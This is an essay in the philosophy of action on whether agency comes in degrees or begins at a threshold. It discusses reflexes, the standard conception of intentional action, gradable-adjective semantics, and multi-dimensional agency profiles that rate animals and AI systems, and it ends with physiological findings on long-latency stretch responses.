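# Whether Agency Comes in Degrees or Requires a Threshold

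## The range of behaviour from reflex to deliberate action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines agency roughly as the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity, and an agent as a being or system that has it. Few people would dispute these definitions, because they leave open the contested question of what acting requires. Gradualists think agency increases little by little between the simplest behaviour and human deliberation. Others think it begins at a definite point, most often where a being can form intentions or act for reasons. Which view is right affects what to say about animals, infants, people's own habits and, lately, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

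One man's morning is enough to show the problem:

1. A puff of air from the window catches him in the eye, and he blinks.
2. He taps his fingers on the table while the kettle boils.
3. He comes back in from the bins and puts his keys down without noticing. Ten minutes later he is hunting for them.
4. On the road the car ahead slows and he brakes, out of habit, with his mind on something else.
5. A sign warns of roadworks. He compares two ways round and takes the longer one, because the shorter one passes a school at drop-off time.

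Nearly everyone agrees about the two ends of this list. The blink is a reflex, a fast response to a stimulus that the individual does not choose. Elisabeth Pacherie's 2025 entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the right stimulus is both necessary and sufficient for a reflex. The man's plans and opinions therefore do not affect whether he blinks. The philosopher Colin McGinn observes in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex* that analytical philosophy of action typically begins by contrasting reflexes like this one with intentional actions.

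The choice of route differs from the blink in almost every respect. The man had to settle which of two routes to take. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, describes a decision as settling an open question by forming an intention. An intention is a state of being set on doing something. It starts the action and guides it, so he keeps looking out for the turning until he has made it. He also acts for a reason, meaning that he acts because of something that, from his own point of view, counts in favour of the action. Here that is the school, which he could give as his reason if a passenger asked why he went the long way.

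Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, distinguishes mere happenings from doings. Galaxies move and noses bleed, but these events have no purpose and nobody does them. A hummingbird drinking from a flower, or a person getting up after a gust has knocked them over, seems to be aiming at something. Ferrero thinks people need to classify a thing in this way before they can deal with it. Someone who tried to avoid a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball would be making a practical mistake as well as a conceptual one. A human pursuer differs further, because one can demand a justification from them. Ferrero admits that some cases are borderline, such as sneezing, laughing at a clown and acting under a compulsion, and says they are hard to classify because they share some features with clear doings. That seems right, but people on both sides of the dispute about whether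 agency comes in degrees could accept it.

The phrase "mere happening" also covers two kinds of change. *On Action and Integration* (Bianchi 2025) distinguishes changes that happen *to* a person, as when acid burns the skin, from changes that happen *in* a person, as when bone marrow makes blood cells. The draught happens to the man at breakfast, but the blink happens in him, since his own nerves and muscles produce it. So the question about the blink is whether the man as a whole moved his eyelid or whether some part of him did.

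The same question arises for every item in the middle of the list. No stimulus forces the man to tap, for example, and he can stop as soon as someone glares at him. But he isn't trying to achieve anything by tapping and may not know he is doing it, so some philosophers call such movements sub-intentional acts, and others doubt that they are acts at all.

The keys and the brake make a more instructive pair, because the man's attention is elsewhere both times. Rigato, who sorts human behaviour into seven types by how it feels from the inside and what brings it about, classifies them differently. She holds that putting keys down absent-mindedly is not an action, and groups it with anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological condition in which one hand does things, such as unbuttoning a shirt, that the patient does not intend and cannot stop. In both cases, she argues, the body makes a coherent movement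 that the person neither intends nor is aware of. She counts distracted driving as action because the steering serves a general intention to arrive safely, and the driver can say afterwards why she turned left.

The line may not hold there. Rigato concedes that the example of the keys is contentious, because absent-minded people still act in character. She might drop her car keys into the wrong pocket of her purse, but she would hardly flush them down the toilet. When a man comes in from the bins and puts his keys down, doing so presumably serves some general intention of his. Ten minutes later he cannot say where they are or why he left them there, but he may have known at the time and forgotten.

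In Rigato's scheme, control increases both below and above her line. A patient with an anarchic hand cannot stop its movements. A person can, with effort, hold back some tics or an outburst of anger, but Rigato still places these below the line. Anyone can easily interrupt a routine, which she places just above it. She concludes that agency comes in degrees, but she also marks the exact row of her table where the agent first becomes involved. Whether these two claims are compatible depends on what comes in degrees and what has the threshold.

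### Agent, action and control

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether a being is an agent, whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action, and how much control it has over what it is doing.

A person is still an agent while blinking or sleeping. Ferrero explains this by distinguishing agents as a kind of being, one with the capacity to act, from the role of agent in a particular movement. Someone whose arm jerks in a spasm remains an agent in the first sense but does not play the role of agent in that movement. A full agent can therefore have any number of reflexes. Likewise, showing that an insect's escape response is a reflex does not show that the insect never acts.

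Ordinary verbs are little help in distinguishing actions from other behaviour. In *Agency*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1971) describes a morning when a violin woke him and he dozed, got up, washed, dressed, stumbled on a rug and spilled his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He counts getting up and spilling the coffee as things he did, the stumble as something that happened to him, and dozing as perhaps borderline. The verbs alone don't mark this distinction. "He blinked", for example, is true of both a reflex and a deliberate signal. "He spilled the coffee" is true if he meant to spill it, if he mistook it for tea and meant to spill the tea, or if somebody jiggled his hand. The spilling is his action in the first two cases but not in the third.

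Control comes in degrees. A beginner who throws a dart is acting, but has rather little control over the throw. A healthy body regulates its temperature far more precisely than most people throw darts, yet this is not something the person does. Precise regulation is therefore not enough for action, and it seems to matter who or what does the regulating. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls. Control, in this theory, has three conditions, which concern the mover's aim, what could or would happen in other circumstances, and what explains the movement. Kelley also treats control as varying along several dimensions. On a theory like this, whether a movement is an action could be a yes-or-no question even though the control that makes it an action varies a good deal.

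Much of the readily available evidence that agency comes in degrees is evidence about control. A drunk man has less control over his walk than a sober one, but it takes a further argument to conclude that his walk is less of an action, and another to conclude that he is less of an agent while drunk.

### The standard conception and its critics

Most philosophers of action have started from the deliberate end of the list, with choices like the one about the route. The standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, treats intentional action as more basic than action in general. An event is someone's action if they do it intentionally under at least one description. The man who intentionally takes the longer road also burns extra petrol and holds up a cyclist. He had neither in mind, but both are his actions because they are the same event under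 other descriptions. By the same test, the man who took his coffee for tea acted, because he was intentionally emptying his cup, while the man whose hand was jiggled did not. Anscombe and the early Davidson added that to act intentionally is simply to act for a reason, and most of their successors still see a close connection between the two. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally.

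Anyone who takes this as the whole truth about agency holds a threshold view. Davidson was tentative about it, treating the claim that "there is a fairly definite subclass of events which are actions" as an assumption and listing oversimplification among its drawbacks.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that philosophers took human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Her earlier encyclopedia entry gives the examples of a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. All of these look purposeful, but none clearly qualifies as intentional if that requires reasons, justification or practical reasoning. The problem extends to human adults, since much of what they do is habitual or impulsive.

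Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about spiders in 1978, in a passage that Butterfill quotes in his lecture notes. A spider, like a person, can be active or passive with respect to the movements of its body. Frankfurt held that the contrast is the same in both cases, so no higher faculty that spiders lack can explain it. The argument depends on the contrast being the same, and a defender of the standard conception can reply that the two contrasts are merely similar.

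Defenders can also weaken their claim. They can say, as the Stanford entry on agency suggests, that their theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Or they can loosen the word "intentional". Ferrero notes that in a weak sense it means little more than goal-directed, perhaps with some mental representation of the goal, and so applies to many animals. In a strong sense it requires understanding goals as goals, being able to plan, and being ready to give and ask for reasons. Either concession saves the conception, but defenders must then stop claiming that agency as such starts where human-style intention does.

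This complaint is compatible with a threshold for agency, and John Hyman and Bianchi both keep one, though they set it lower. As Bianchi reports, Hyman counts ducking a blow, shifting one's posture to keep balance and talking in one's sleep as human actions with no intention behind them. But Hyman holds that a movement belongs to the whole person only if it results from the motor and cognitive systems working together to serve the organism's ends, which a heartbeat does not. Bianchi finds this condition slightly wrong, because someone can do a long calculation in their head without any apparent help from the motor system. He would instead emphasise executive functions, the abilities by which people direct and inhibit what they are doing.

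### What would count for each view

Gradualists hold that agency comes in degrees, on one scale or several. Their usual motive, as Pollon (2019) states it in *Agency in the Natural World*, is that human agency, like other human traits, is probably continuous with that of other organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* applies the same thought to human development: if infants have no agency at all, it is hard to explain how they grow into people who reason about what to do.

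On a threshold view, something is an agent, or a piece of behaviour an action, only if it meets a definite condition. People who hold this view can accept that some agents are more skilful, more far-sighted or better at resisting temptation than others. They think these traits do not make one agent more of an agent than another, just as having more stamina does not make a person more alive.

Gradualism gains support if researchers can find animals, infants and patients who have some of the abilities used in choosing a route but lack others, and if explanation by goals does not suddenly stop working at any single step. A threshold view gains support if many things change together at some step. The most likely candidate is the step at which it begins to make sense to ask for a justification, as it does with the driver but not with the dog.

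Ferrero raises a question that is probably more fundamental than either of these. Richer kinds of agency might add powers to the simpler kinds without changing them, or might transform them. If reasoning transforms the simpler kinds, then habitual braking by a creature that can reason differs in kind from an animal's habit, however similar the movements look, and a scale that covered both would measure little more than that resemblance.

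Hard cases alone don't support either the view that agency comes in degrees or the view that it requires a threshold. Dozing may be a borderline case because nothing settles whether the word "action" applies to it. This is different from dozing being an action to a small degree.

The man's morning also poses a problem for the gradualist, because behaviours that seem to form a single scale rank differently by purpose and by control. The blink protects the eye while the tapping achieves nothing, so the blink ranks higher by purpose. But the man can stop tapping, so the blink ranks well below it by control. A gradualist who wants one scale has to say which ranking measures agency, and why.

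## What it could mean for agency to come in degrees

By purpose the man's blink outranks his tapping, and by control it ranks below it. That is awkward for a gradualist who wants a single scale, but not every gradualist wants one. "Agency comes in degrees" can mean at least four things:

- Agency is one quantity, like weight. Any two agents have amounts of the same thing, and either one has more or the amounts are equal.
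- Agency is several quantities, like the length, width and height of a box, and an agent can have more of one and less of another.
- The word "agent" has borderline cases, in which nothing settles whether it applies.
- Agency comes in distinct kinds that stand in an order, as caterpillar, chrysalis and butterfly do.

None of these claims implies any of the others. An exam with a pass mark of 40 has a single scale but no borderline cases, because 39 fails and 40 passes. Boxes vary in three dimensions, and whether a long flat box is bigger than a short tall one has no answer until we decide what "bigger" measures. A hovercraft is a borderline case of a boat, but being a boat isn't a quantity that a hovercraft has half of. A butterfly is at a later stage of development than a caterpillar, but it isn't more of an insect.

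The exam example matters most for the dispute with threshold views because it has both a scale of marks and a pass mark. If students with 45 and 90 marks both pass, the second hasn't passed to a greater degree. On a threshold view, foresight and self-control are like marks, and being an agent is like passing. (Arguments for people's equal status often have this structure too.) So gradualists have to show that having more of these abilities means having more agency, and not just more of what agency requires.

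### Tall, bent and straight

Some ordinary words combine a threshold and a scale more closely than "passed" does. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, analyse an adjective such as "expensive" as a function that assigns each thing a degree, in this case its cost. A scale is a set of degrees ordered along a dimension such as cost or height. To call something "expensive", without "more" or "less", is to say that its degree meets some standard. Adjectives differ in where that standard comes from.

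The standard for counting as "tall" or "expensive" shifts with the context. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with other things called Pathfinder, which include mountain bikes and a sport utility vehicle. For "bent", "wet" and "awake", the standard is fixed at the bottom of the scale, so a rod is bent if it departs from straight at all. For "straight", "dry" and "full", the standard is fixed at the top.

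Kennedy and McNally support this classification with tests of what follows from what, and the tests carry over to "agent":

| Pattern | When the word applies | What a comparison implies | What "agent" would then mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall", "long" | The degree exceeds a standard set by the context | "Rod A is longer than rod B" does not imply that either rod is long | Something with a lot of agency for the kind of thing under discussion |
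| "Bent", "wet" | The degree is above zero | "The floor is wetter than the countertop" implies that the floor is wet | Anything with some agency |
| "Straight", "dry" | The degree is the maximum | "The floor is drier than the countertop" implies that the countertop is not dry | Only something with complete agency |

If "agent" works like "tall", a robot vacuum cleaner may count as an agent compared with other household appliances but not compared with the people in the house. Two speakers making different comparisons could then give opposite answers and both be right.

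One bent rod can be more bent than another, but there is still a definite point where bending begins. If agency works the same way, threshold theorists are right that it starts at a definite point, and gradualists are right that it increases from there.

Some philosophers also follow the "straight" pattern, at least in practice. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, observes that recent philosophers have mostly tried to describe an ideal agent, one that is "always and one-hundred-percent an agent", and to understand real agents as falling short of it. Taken strictly, a maximum standard would mean that no actual person is an agent. But people use words with a maximum standard loosely, as when they call a theatre empty though a handful of people are in it, and they could call each other agents just as loosely.

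Ordinary usage doesn't decide between these patterns. It seems one could say "A thermostat is more of an agent than a doorstop" without believing that thermostats are agents, which would fit "tall". But someone who thinks thermostats have no agency at all will reject the sentence, which fits "bent". Another complication is that "agent" is a noun. Kennedy and McNally hold that nouns and verbs can also be gradable, but they work out their theory for adjectives.

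*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that writers on AI increasingly prefer "agentic" to "agent", partly because the noun is so ambiguous. The adjective makes comparisons easier, but they may not be comparisons of agency. One program could be more agentic than another without either being an agent, just as one adult can be more childish than another without either being a child.

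Gradualists tend to overlook that a word can follow the "bent" pattern, with its standard at the bottom of a scale, only if the scale has a bottom. A gradualist who also wants a line between agents and non-agents therefore has to say what it would be to have no agency at all.

### The argument from small steps

Human development supplies a well-known kind of argument against any line. A newly fertilised egg is not an agent and a ten-year-old is. Roughly 340 million seconds separate them, and it seems absurd that one of those seconds turned a non-agent into an agent. Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

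1. A newly fertilised egg is not an agent.
2. If a developing human is not an agent at one moment, it is not an agent a second later.
3. Therefore a ten-year-old is not an agent.

The conclusion is false and the first premise is true, so the problem must be with the second. There could still be a line between agents and non-agents, and agency need not increase gradually throughout.

The same reasoning about height shows what is wrong with that inference. An adult who is 1.4 metres tall is not tall. If one more millimetre never makes someone tall, then after 600 such steps, an adult of two metres is not tall either. The sensible conclusion is that "tall" is vague, not that the two adults are much the same height. Kennedy and McNally describe things that fall between the standards for "large" and "small" and are neither, and they treat the possibility of such borderline cases as a defining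 property of vague words.

The argument from small steps shows at most that "agent" has borderline cases. It doesn't show that an infant halfway between the egg and the ten-year-old has half of the ten-year-old's agency, because it might be unsettled whether the infant is an agent. It gives even less support to the claim that the egg and the ten-year-old don't differ in kind.

Even vagueness doesn't strictly follow. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If he is right, premise 2 is false of some particular second.

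Premise 2 could also fail in a more ordinary way. Water that cools by a tenth of a degree at a time stays liquid for many steps and then freezes. Something similar might happen in a developing brain if two systems that had worked separately began to work together, quite suddenly enabling the infant to do things for a purpose. Whether anything like this happens is an empirical question, and the argument from small steps depends on the assumption that it doesn't.

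Defenders of a threshold view therefore concede little here. They have to admit that the line may have a blurred edge, but not that it is unimportant or that things on the same side of it have different amounts of agency.

### Continuity, and how far down it goes

*A Gradualist Metaphysics of Agency* (Aguilar and Buckareff 2015) describes someone who finishes a meal, wants a beer, finds none in the fridge and walks to the corner store. The person's cat finishes eating at the same time, looks for a comfortable place and starts cleaning its face. Both may be doing this on autopilot, and both are also digesting. Aguilar and Buckareff think the person and the cat are doing something in all these cases. They count the walking and the grooming as intentional agency, and the digesting as "a very modest species of (quasi-) agency".

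Aguilar and Buckareff sort agents into three groups, according to *Agency, Freedom, and Moral Responsibility*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book containing their chapter. A quasi-agent needs only causal powers. A full agent must also have mental states that are about things and have a certain complexity. A rational agent must also respond to reasons as reasons, so that others can hold it accountable. Cats are full agents, and only humans are rational agents. Aguilar and Buckareff place all three groups on one continuum, with rational agents as its most complex members.

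The view that agency comes in degrees is appealing partly because of how agency could have evolved. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) points out that even very simple agency helps an organism get what it needs. That makes it easier to understand how agency could have evolved from parts that were not agents, and how richer forms could have followed. This is a good reason to expect simple agents as well as sophisticated ones. But a property can evolve gradually without every ancestor having some degree of it. Birds, for example, descend by small steps from fish that could not fly at all. Chai and Railton's account begins with components that have no agency, so it implies that agency started at some stage, even if the start was blurred.

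Aguilar and Buckareff set the minimum for agency much lower. Gunnemyr and Felix's review of the book, *Agency, Freedom, and Moral Responsibility*, lists three marks of what the chapter calls quasi-intentionality: the state is directed at something, that thing may be absent, and it may be indeterminate which thing it is. Chemicals can meet these conditions because they are disposed to react with other substances. Table salt would presumably qualify, because its disposition to dissolve is directed at water, exists even when no water is present, and isn't directed at any particular water.

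Gunnemyr and Felix see no reason to accept a conception of intentionality on which chemicals have intentions. They say the word "disposition" already covers what salt has. Ferrero similarly warns against defining agency as making things happen, since the sun causes sunburn and vinegar curdles milk. Aguilar and Buckareff can answer that quasi-intentionality is necessary but not sufficient for full agency. They then need not call salt a full agent, but they still have to place it somewhere on the scale of agency.

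A scale can be useful even if everything falls somewhere on it, as everything does on the temperature scale. But temperature is the same quantity in an ice cube and in an oven, and Aguilar and Buckareff likewise need the cat to have more of what the salt has. The cat does have more dispositions, and more complicated ones. But so does a hurricane compared with a raindrop, and nobody thinks this brings the hurricane closer to acting as a cat does when it grooms itself. Greater complexity is therefore not always more agency, and once a gradualist says which kind of complexity counts, salt may well turn out to have no agency at all.

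Digestion is a harder case than salt because it does serve the cat. Digesting may seem less like an action than grooming because it involves only a little agency. Another possible explanation is that digestion, like the regulation of body temperature, isn't something the whole animal does, in which case it is no part of the cat's agency. A single scale from digestion to grooming doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

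The upper end of the scale also raises a problem. Aguilar and Buckareff say that rational agents differ from other agents in complexity, not in kind, because they can act for a wider range of reasons. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the reasons themselves seem to differ in kind. A cat can respond to hunger or to an approaching dog, but its owner can also respond to the thought that taking the last beer would be unfair, and it is hard to see how adding more reasons of the cat's sort would amount to that. If the objection is right, Aguilar and Buckareff have described an ordered series of kinds, at least at the top, rather than amounts of one quantity. A philosopher who sets the threshold for agency at acting for reasons could then accept much of their picture and disagree only about which group to call "agents".

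### Five dimensions in place of one

Gradualists also argue that yes-or-no verdicts leave out too much. If only humans are agents, or if practically all animals and AI systems are, then knowing that something is an agent tells us little about how a bacterium, a jay and a chess engine differ. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, makes this argument and proposes to give each system an agency profile, meaning a set of ratings on several separate scales. He has five:

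| Dimension | What raises the rating | Examples that reach the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some states to others and acting on the preference | All living beings; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; learning about the world | All animals; a game-playing program that learns from reward |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anybody else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
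| Planning | Planning far ahead; having learned that one thing is useful for getting another | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; programs that learn from reward |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, with beliefs and the ability to reflect on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung understands "aims for" as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does: a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A table fails this test. So does a pocket calculator, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state, and saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict its answers. A chess engine passes, since its opponent plays better by assuming that it wants to capture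 the queen. To rate highly on goal-directedness, a system must choose actions by their expected outcomes rather than by habit.

Autonomy has two levels, minimal and high. A television lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone switches it on, and Dung says the same of a chatbot that waits for a prompt. A video game character that keeps moving without prompting has minimal autonomy. High autonomy requires a system to learn enough to develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not give it. Cats have high autonomy because their behaviour doesn't follow fixed patterns and they acquire new preferences during their lives.

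A system has more efficacy the less a human has to do. A system that only supplies information for a person to act on has none. One that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little, as does a program whose actions affect only a virtual world. A system that changes the physical world to suit its goals without help or monitoring has a lot. Dung accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency even though they rate highly on everything else.

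On one account, planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value, which means pursuing something because it makes a later goal possible. This sensitivity has to be learned, so an inborn sequence of movements does not count, however well it works. A system that can plan further ahead rates higher.

Many threshold theorists define agency in terms of intentionality, which Dung treats as one of five dimensions. Dung thinks a system can act intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Beliefs, on this account, are states of information that the system can combine with one another and with different motives, and revise in light of evidence. Dung leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting intentionally.

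A profile of this kind is clearly more informative than the word "agent" alone, but it is less clear that this favours gradualism. A threshold theorist can consistently accept all five ratings, agree that the jay plans further ahead than the bacterium, and still hold that only beings with some intentionality are agents. Dung's best reply is that earlier research has connected every one of his dimensions with agency. That is good evidence that the dimensions are related to agency, but weaker evidence that scoring higher on them means having more agency.

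### The line at the bottom

Dung's gradualist account contains a threshold. He imagines a robot that selects its movements at random. Strictly speaking, the robot is autonomous and efficacious, since it starts moving by itself and affects its surroundings without help. But Dung argues that its behaviour has no systematic purpose, and that real independence arguably requires goals of one's own. He therefore holds that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to rate above zero on any of the other four dimensions. Otherwise, he treats those four as conceptually independent, so a system could rate highly on any of them and low on the rest.

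This condition determines whether the random robot counts as an agent. Dung says that a system is not an agent if it fails the minimum on every dimension. Without the condition, the robot would pass on autonomy and efficacy and so would be an agent. With it, the robot rates zero on every dimension, and a single test for agency replaces five. Dung's "arguably" matters because the ratings themselves don't put the line at goal-directedness, and one could dispute his reason for putting it there.

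He also gives truth conditions for comparisons. Someone who says that system A has higher agency than system B may have a particular dimension in mind. Otherwise, the statement is true if A rates at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. In symbols, where a₁ to a₅ are A's ratings and b₁ to b₅ are B's:

A has more agency than B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

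If this holds for some A and B, then A rates above zero on at least one dimension. By Dung's condition, A must then be minimally goal-directed, and so A is an agent. The comparison therefore implies "agent", just as "wetter than the countertop" implies "wet". On Dung's account, "agent" follows the pattern of "bent", because agency comes in degrees but a thing must meet a threshold to have any.

The line he draws may still be blurred, since he expects borderline cases and the usefulness of attributing a goal to something can itself increase gradually. But he and the philosophers who think agency begins with reasons agree that there is a line, and disagree about whether bacteria are above it.

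### A ranking with a gap

Dung's rule for comparisons leaves many pairs unranked. Take a cat, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a program that plans a haulage firm's deliveries for weeks ahead and gives the plan to a human dispatcher. The following ratings, from 0 to 4, are invented:

| | Cat | Robot vacuum | Delivery planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 2 | 1 |
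| Efficacy | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Planning | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Intentionality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The cat has more agency than the vacuum because it rates higher on all five dimensions. The planner has neither more nor less agency than the cat, because it rates higher on planning and lower on everything else. It can't be ranked against the vacuum either, because it rates higher on goal-directedness and planning but lower on autonomy and efficacy. In both of the planner's comparisons, there is no overall answer to which system has more agency, but this doesn't mean the two have equal agency.

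One could force a ranking by adding up the ratings, which puts the planner above the vacuum, 7 to 6. But a plain total gives every dimension the same weight. If efficacy counts double, the vacuum wins 8 to 7. If planning counts five times as much as the other dimensions, the planner beats the cat, 23 to 22. Only the cat's ranking above the vacuum holds for every choice of positive weights. In general, Dung's rule ranks one system above another exactly when every choice of positive weights would do so.

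Totals require matching units as well as weights, and it isn't obvious that the units match. Kennedy and McNally point out that one can say a man is as wide as he is tall, since both adjectives describe length, but that "as wide as he is punctual" makes no sense. Adding a point for efficacy to a point for planning may be more like adding width to punctuality. Dung's rule avoids the problem by never comparing ratings across dimensions. Researchers who calculate a single number from behaviour have to solve it another way.

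Unless the dimensions of agency are weighted against each other, adding more of them makes it harder to rank systems. If ratings on five dimensions were independent and never tied, one system would rate higher than the other on all five in only one pair out of 16. With seven dimensions, it would be one in 64. Real ratings are probably not independent, because clever animals tend to be good at several things, so the actual proportions should be higher. Still, a gradualist who adds dimensions to describe agents more fully will usually be able to say less often which of two agents has more agency.

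### Who chooses the dimensions

Chai and Railton have seven. They also describe each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions and prefer profiles to a single ranking, but they divide agency up differently:

1. Representation: detecting features of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviour open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using internal resources to pursue them.
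3. Expectation: combining representations and goals to assign expected values to possible behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when outcomes differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

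Unlike the dimensions on Dung's list, some of these are built from others. Expectation is built from representation and goal-directedness, and autonomy is how independently a system uses all its other capacities. A system that represents very little can't rate highly on expectation, so the dimensions will tend to increase together. Chai and Railton suggest that agents may form clusters in the space of these dimensions, and that the clusters might correspond to types of agent. There could then be distinct kinds of agent even though the scales are continuous and no line is drawn between the kinds.

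Chai and Railton's low-end examples are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. The vacuum learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited sort, because the best explanation of their behavior is that they use information and internal resources to accomplish a task. A grain of sand in a current may follow a path similar to the larva's, but no such explanation fits it. Chai and Railton are vaguer about cases between the sand and the larva. A motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic dimension of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, but they say only that people don't credit it with much agency.

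Chai and Railton do not include efficacy among their seven capacities. Someone with locked-in syndrome can still represent, expect, learn and make plans, so they lose much less on Chai and Railton's account than on Dung's. Chai and Railton also leave out reflection on oneself, which they class with logical reasoning and episodic memory as something more sophisticated agents have in addition. A person's advantage over a cat would therefore look smaller on their seven capacities than on Dung's five dimensions.

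Other recent lists differ even more. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions, including a creative one and a social one that covers enforcing boundaries in relationships. Each dimension has three subdivisions, and if the resulting 21 ratings were independent, Dung's rule would rank about one pair of systems in a million. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of people talking with a humanlike chatbot, uses intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adds a social dimension because it studies AI systems that influence each other. Some dimensions don't come in degrees. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This produces eight types of agency, none of which is a higher degree of agency than another.

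Much of this variety comes from the different purposes the lists serve. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses four graded dimensions to profile the Go program AlphaGo, two chatbots and Waymo's self-driving system, then draws consequences for governance. *Active Inference* (2026) criticises the numbered levels of driving automation and similar schemes for implying that autonomy is a single spectrum. But a regulator who only needs to know how closely a human has to watch the road may have good reason to want a single spectrum.

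Lists of the dimensions of agency sometimes disagree about whether a change increases or decreases it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as the dimensions that appear most often in the literature, and concedes that they may not be sufficient. Preference rigidity is presumably how strongly a system's preferences resist change. For Dung, the highest level of intentionality includes being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them. A system that became more willing to reconsider what it wanted could therefore gain agency on Dung's list and lose it on the other, and weighting the dimensions differently would not remove this disagreement about direction.

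One way to avoid the choice might be to find a single property that makes something an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes the ability to model what would happen if one took different actions. The other dimensions would then only describe what agents are like. A sponge larva would probably not qualify, and the proposal needs an argument for why this ability, rather than the larva's pursuit of a place to live, makes something an agent.

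Dung leaves open whether to take what he calls the metaphysical approach to agency or the pragmatic one. On the metaphysical approach, an account of agency tries to capture what agency really is, and its usefulness is evidence that it has succeeded. On the pragmatic approach, the account only has to be useful for purposes such as comparing species or judging risks. If the pragmatic approach is right, a regulator and an animal psychologist can use different dimensions and weights without disagreeing, and a threshold theorist has no reason to object to either. If the metaphysical approach is right, at least one of them may be using the wrong dimensions or weights, and a gradualist has to explain what makes them wrong.

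## Control of movement in reflexes, idle movements and absent-minded acts

Dung's scales rate whole systems, but gradualists usually also think that agency varies between movements, so that a blink has less of it than a routine action, and a routine action less than a considered choice. Physiologists can time movements to the millisecond, so this is one of the few places where experiments bear directly on the dispute. The experiments show that control increases from the fastest responses to the slowest, but it is less clear what this increase consists of.

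### A push on the arm

Suppose a woman is holding a full cup when somebody knocks her forearm. She will probably save most of the coffee, and her muscles begin correcting the knock before she has had time to do anything about it. In the laboratory, a robot supplies the knock and electrodes on the skin record what the muscles do. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, divides the activity into three periods:

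| Response | Time after the push | Where it comes from | If the person tries not to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-latency | 20–45 ms | Spinal cord only | It stays the same |
| Long-latency | 50–100 ms | Spinal cord, brainstem and motor cortex | It shrinks but does not disappear |
| Voluntary | From about 100 ms | A much wider network in the brain | It can disappear completely |

A doctor who taps a tendon with a hammer is testing the short-latency response. The tap stretches a muscle, the muscle signals the stretch to the spinal cord, and the cord makes the same muscle contract. At the other extreme, a voluntary response can connect almost any stimulus with almost any movement. For example, people can easily flick a finger when they feel a tap on the foot.

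The long-latency response is harder to classify. In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond told people either to resist or to let go, then suddenly pulled on their arm to stretch the biceps. The instruction changed a response that began only about 50 milliseconds after the pull. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* (2015) puts the fastest voluntary responses to such stimuli at 90 to 100 milliseconds, so researchers generally treat anything earlier as involuntary. By that standard, the response Hammond found came too early to be voluntary, but it still depended on what the person had agreed to do. People had no time to decide after the pull, but the decision they had made beforehand changed how their nervous systems reacted to it.

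The long-latency response also accounts for how the arm is built. Because the upper arm and forearm are linked, a force at the elbow can move the shoulder. Kurtzer describes an experiment in which a robot moved the shoulder by the same amount, once with a force at the shoulder and once with a force at the elbow. The short-latency response in the shoulder muscle was identical, as expected from the equal stretch. The long-latency response was larger when the force was at the shoulder, where more correction was needed. When the robot moved only the elbow, the shoulder muscle didn't stretch and gave no short-latency response, but it still gave a long-latency response that opposed the force.

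Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, argues that the long-latency response has most of the defining abilities of voluntary control, and speculates that it may have all of them, within the limits of the time available. If so, a reflex and a voluntary movement might differ largely in how much time the nervous system has to produce them.

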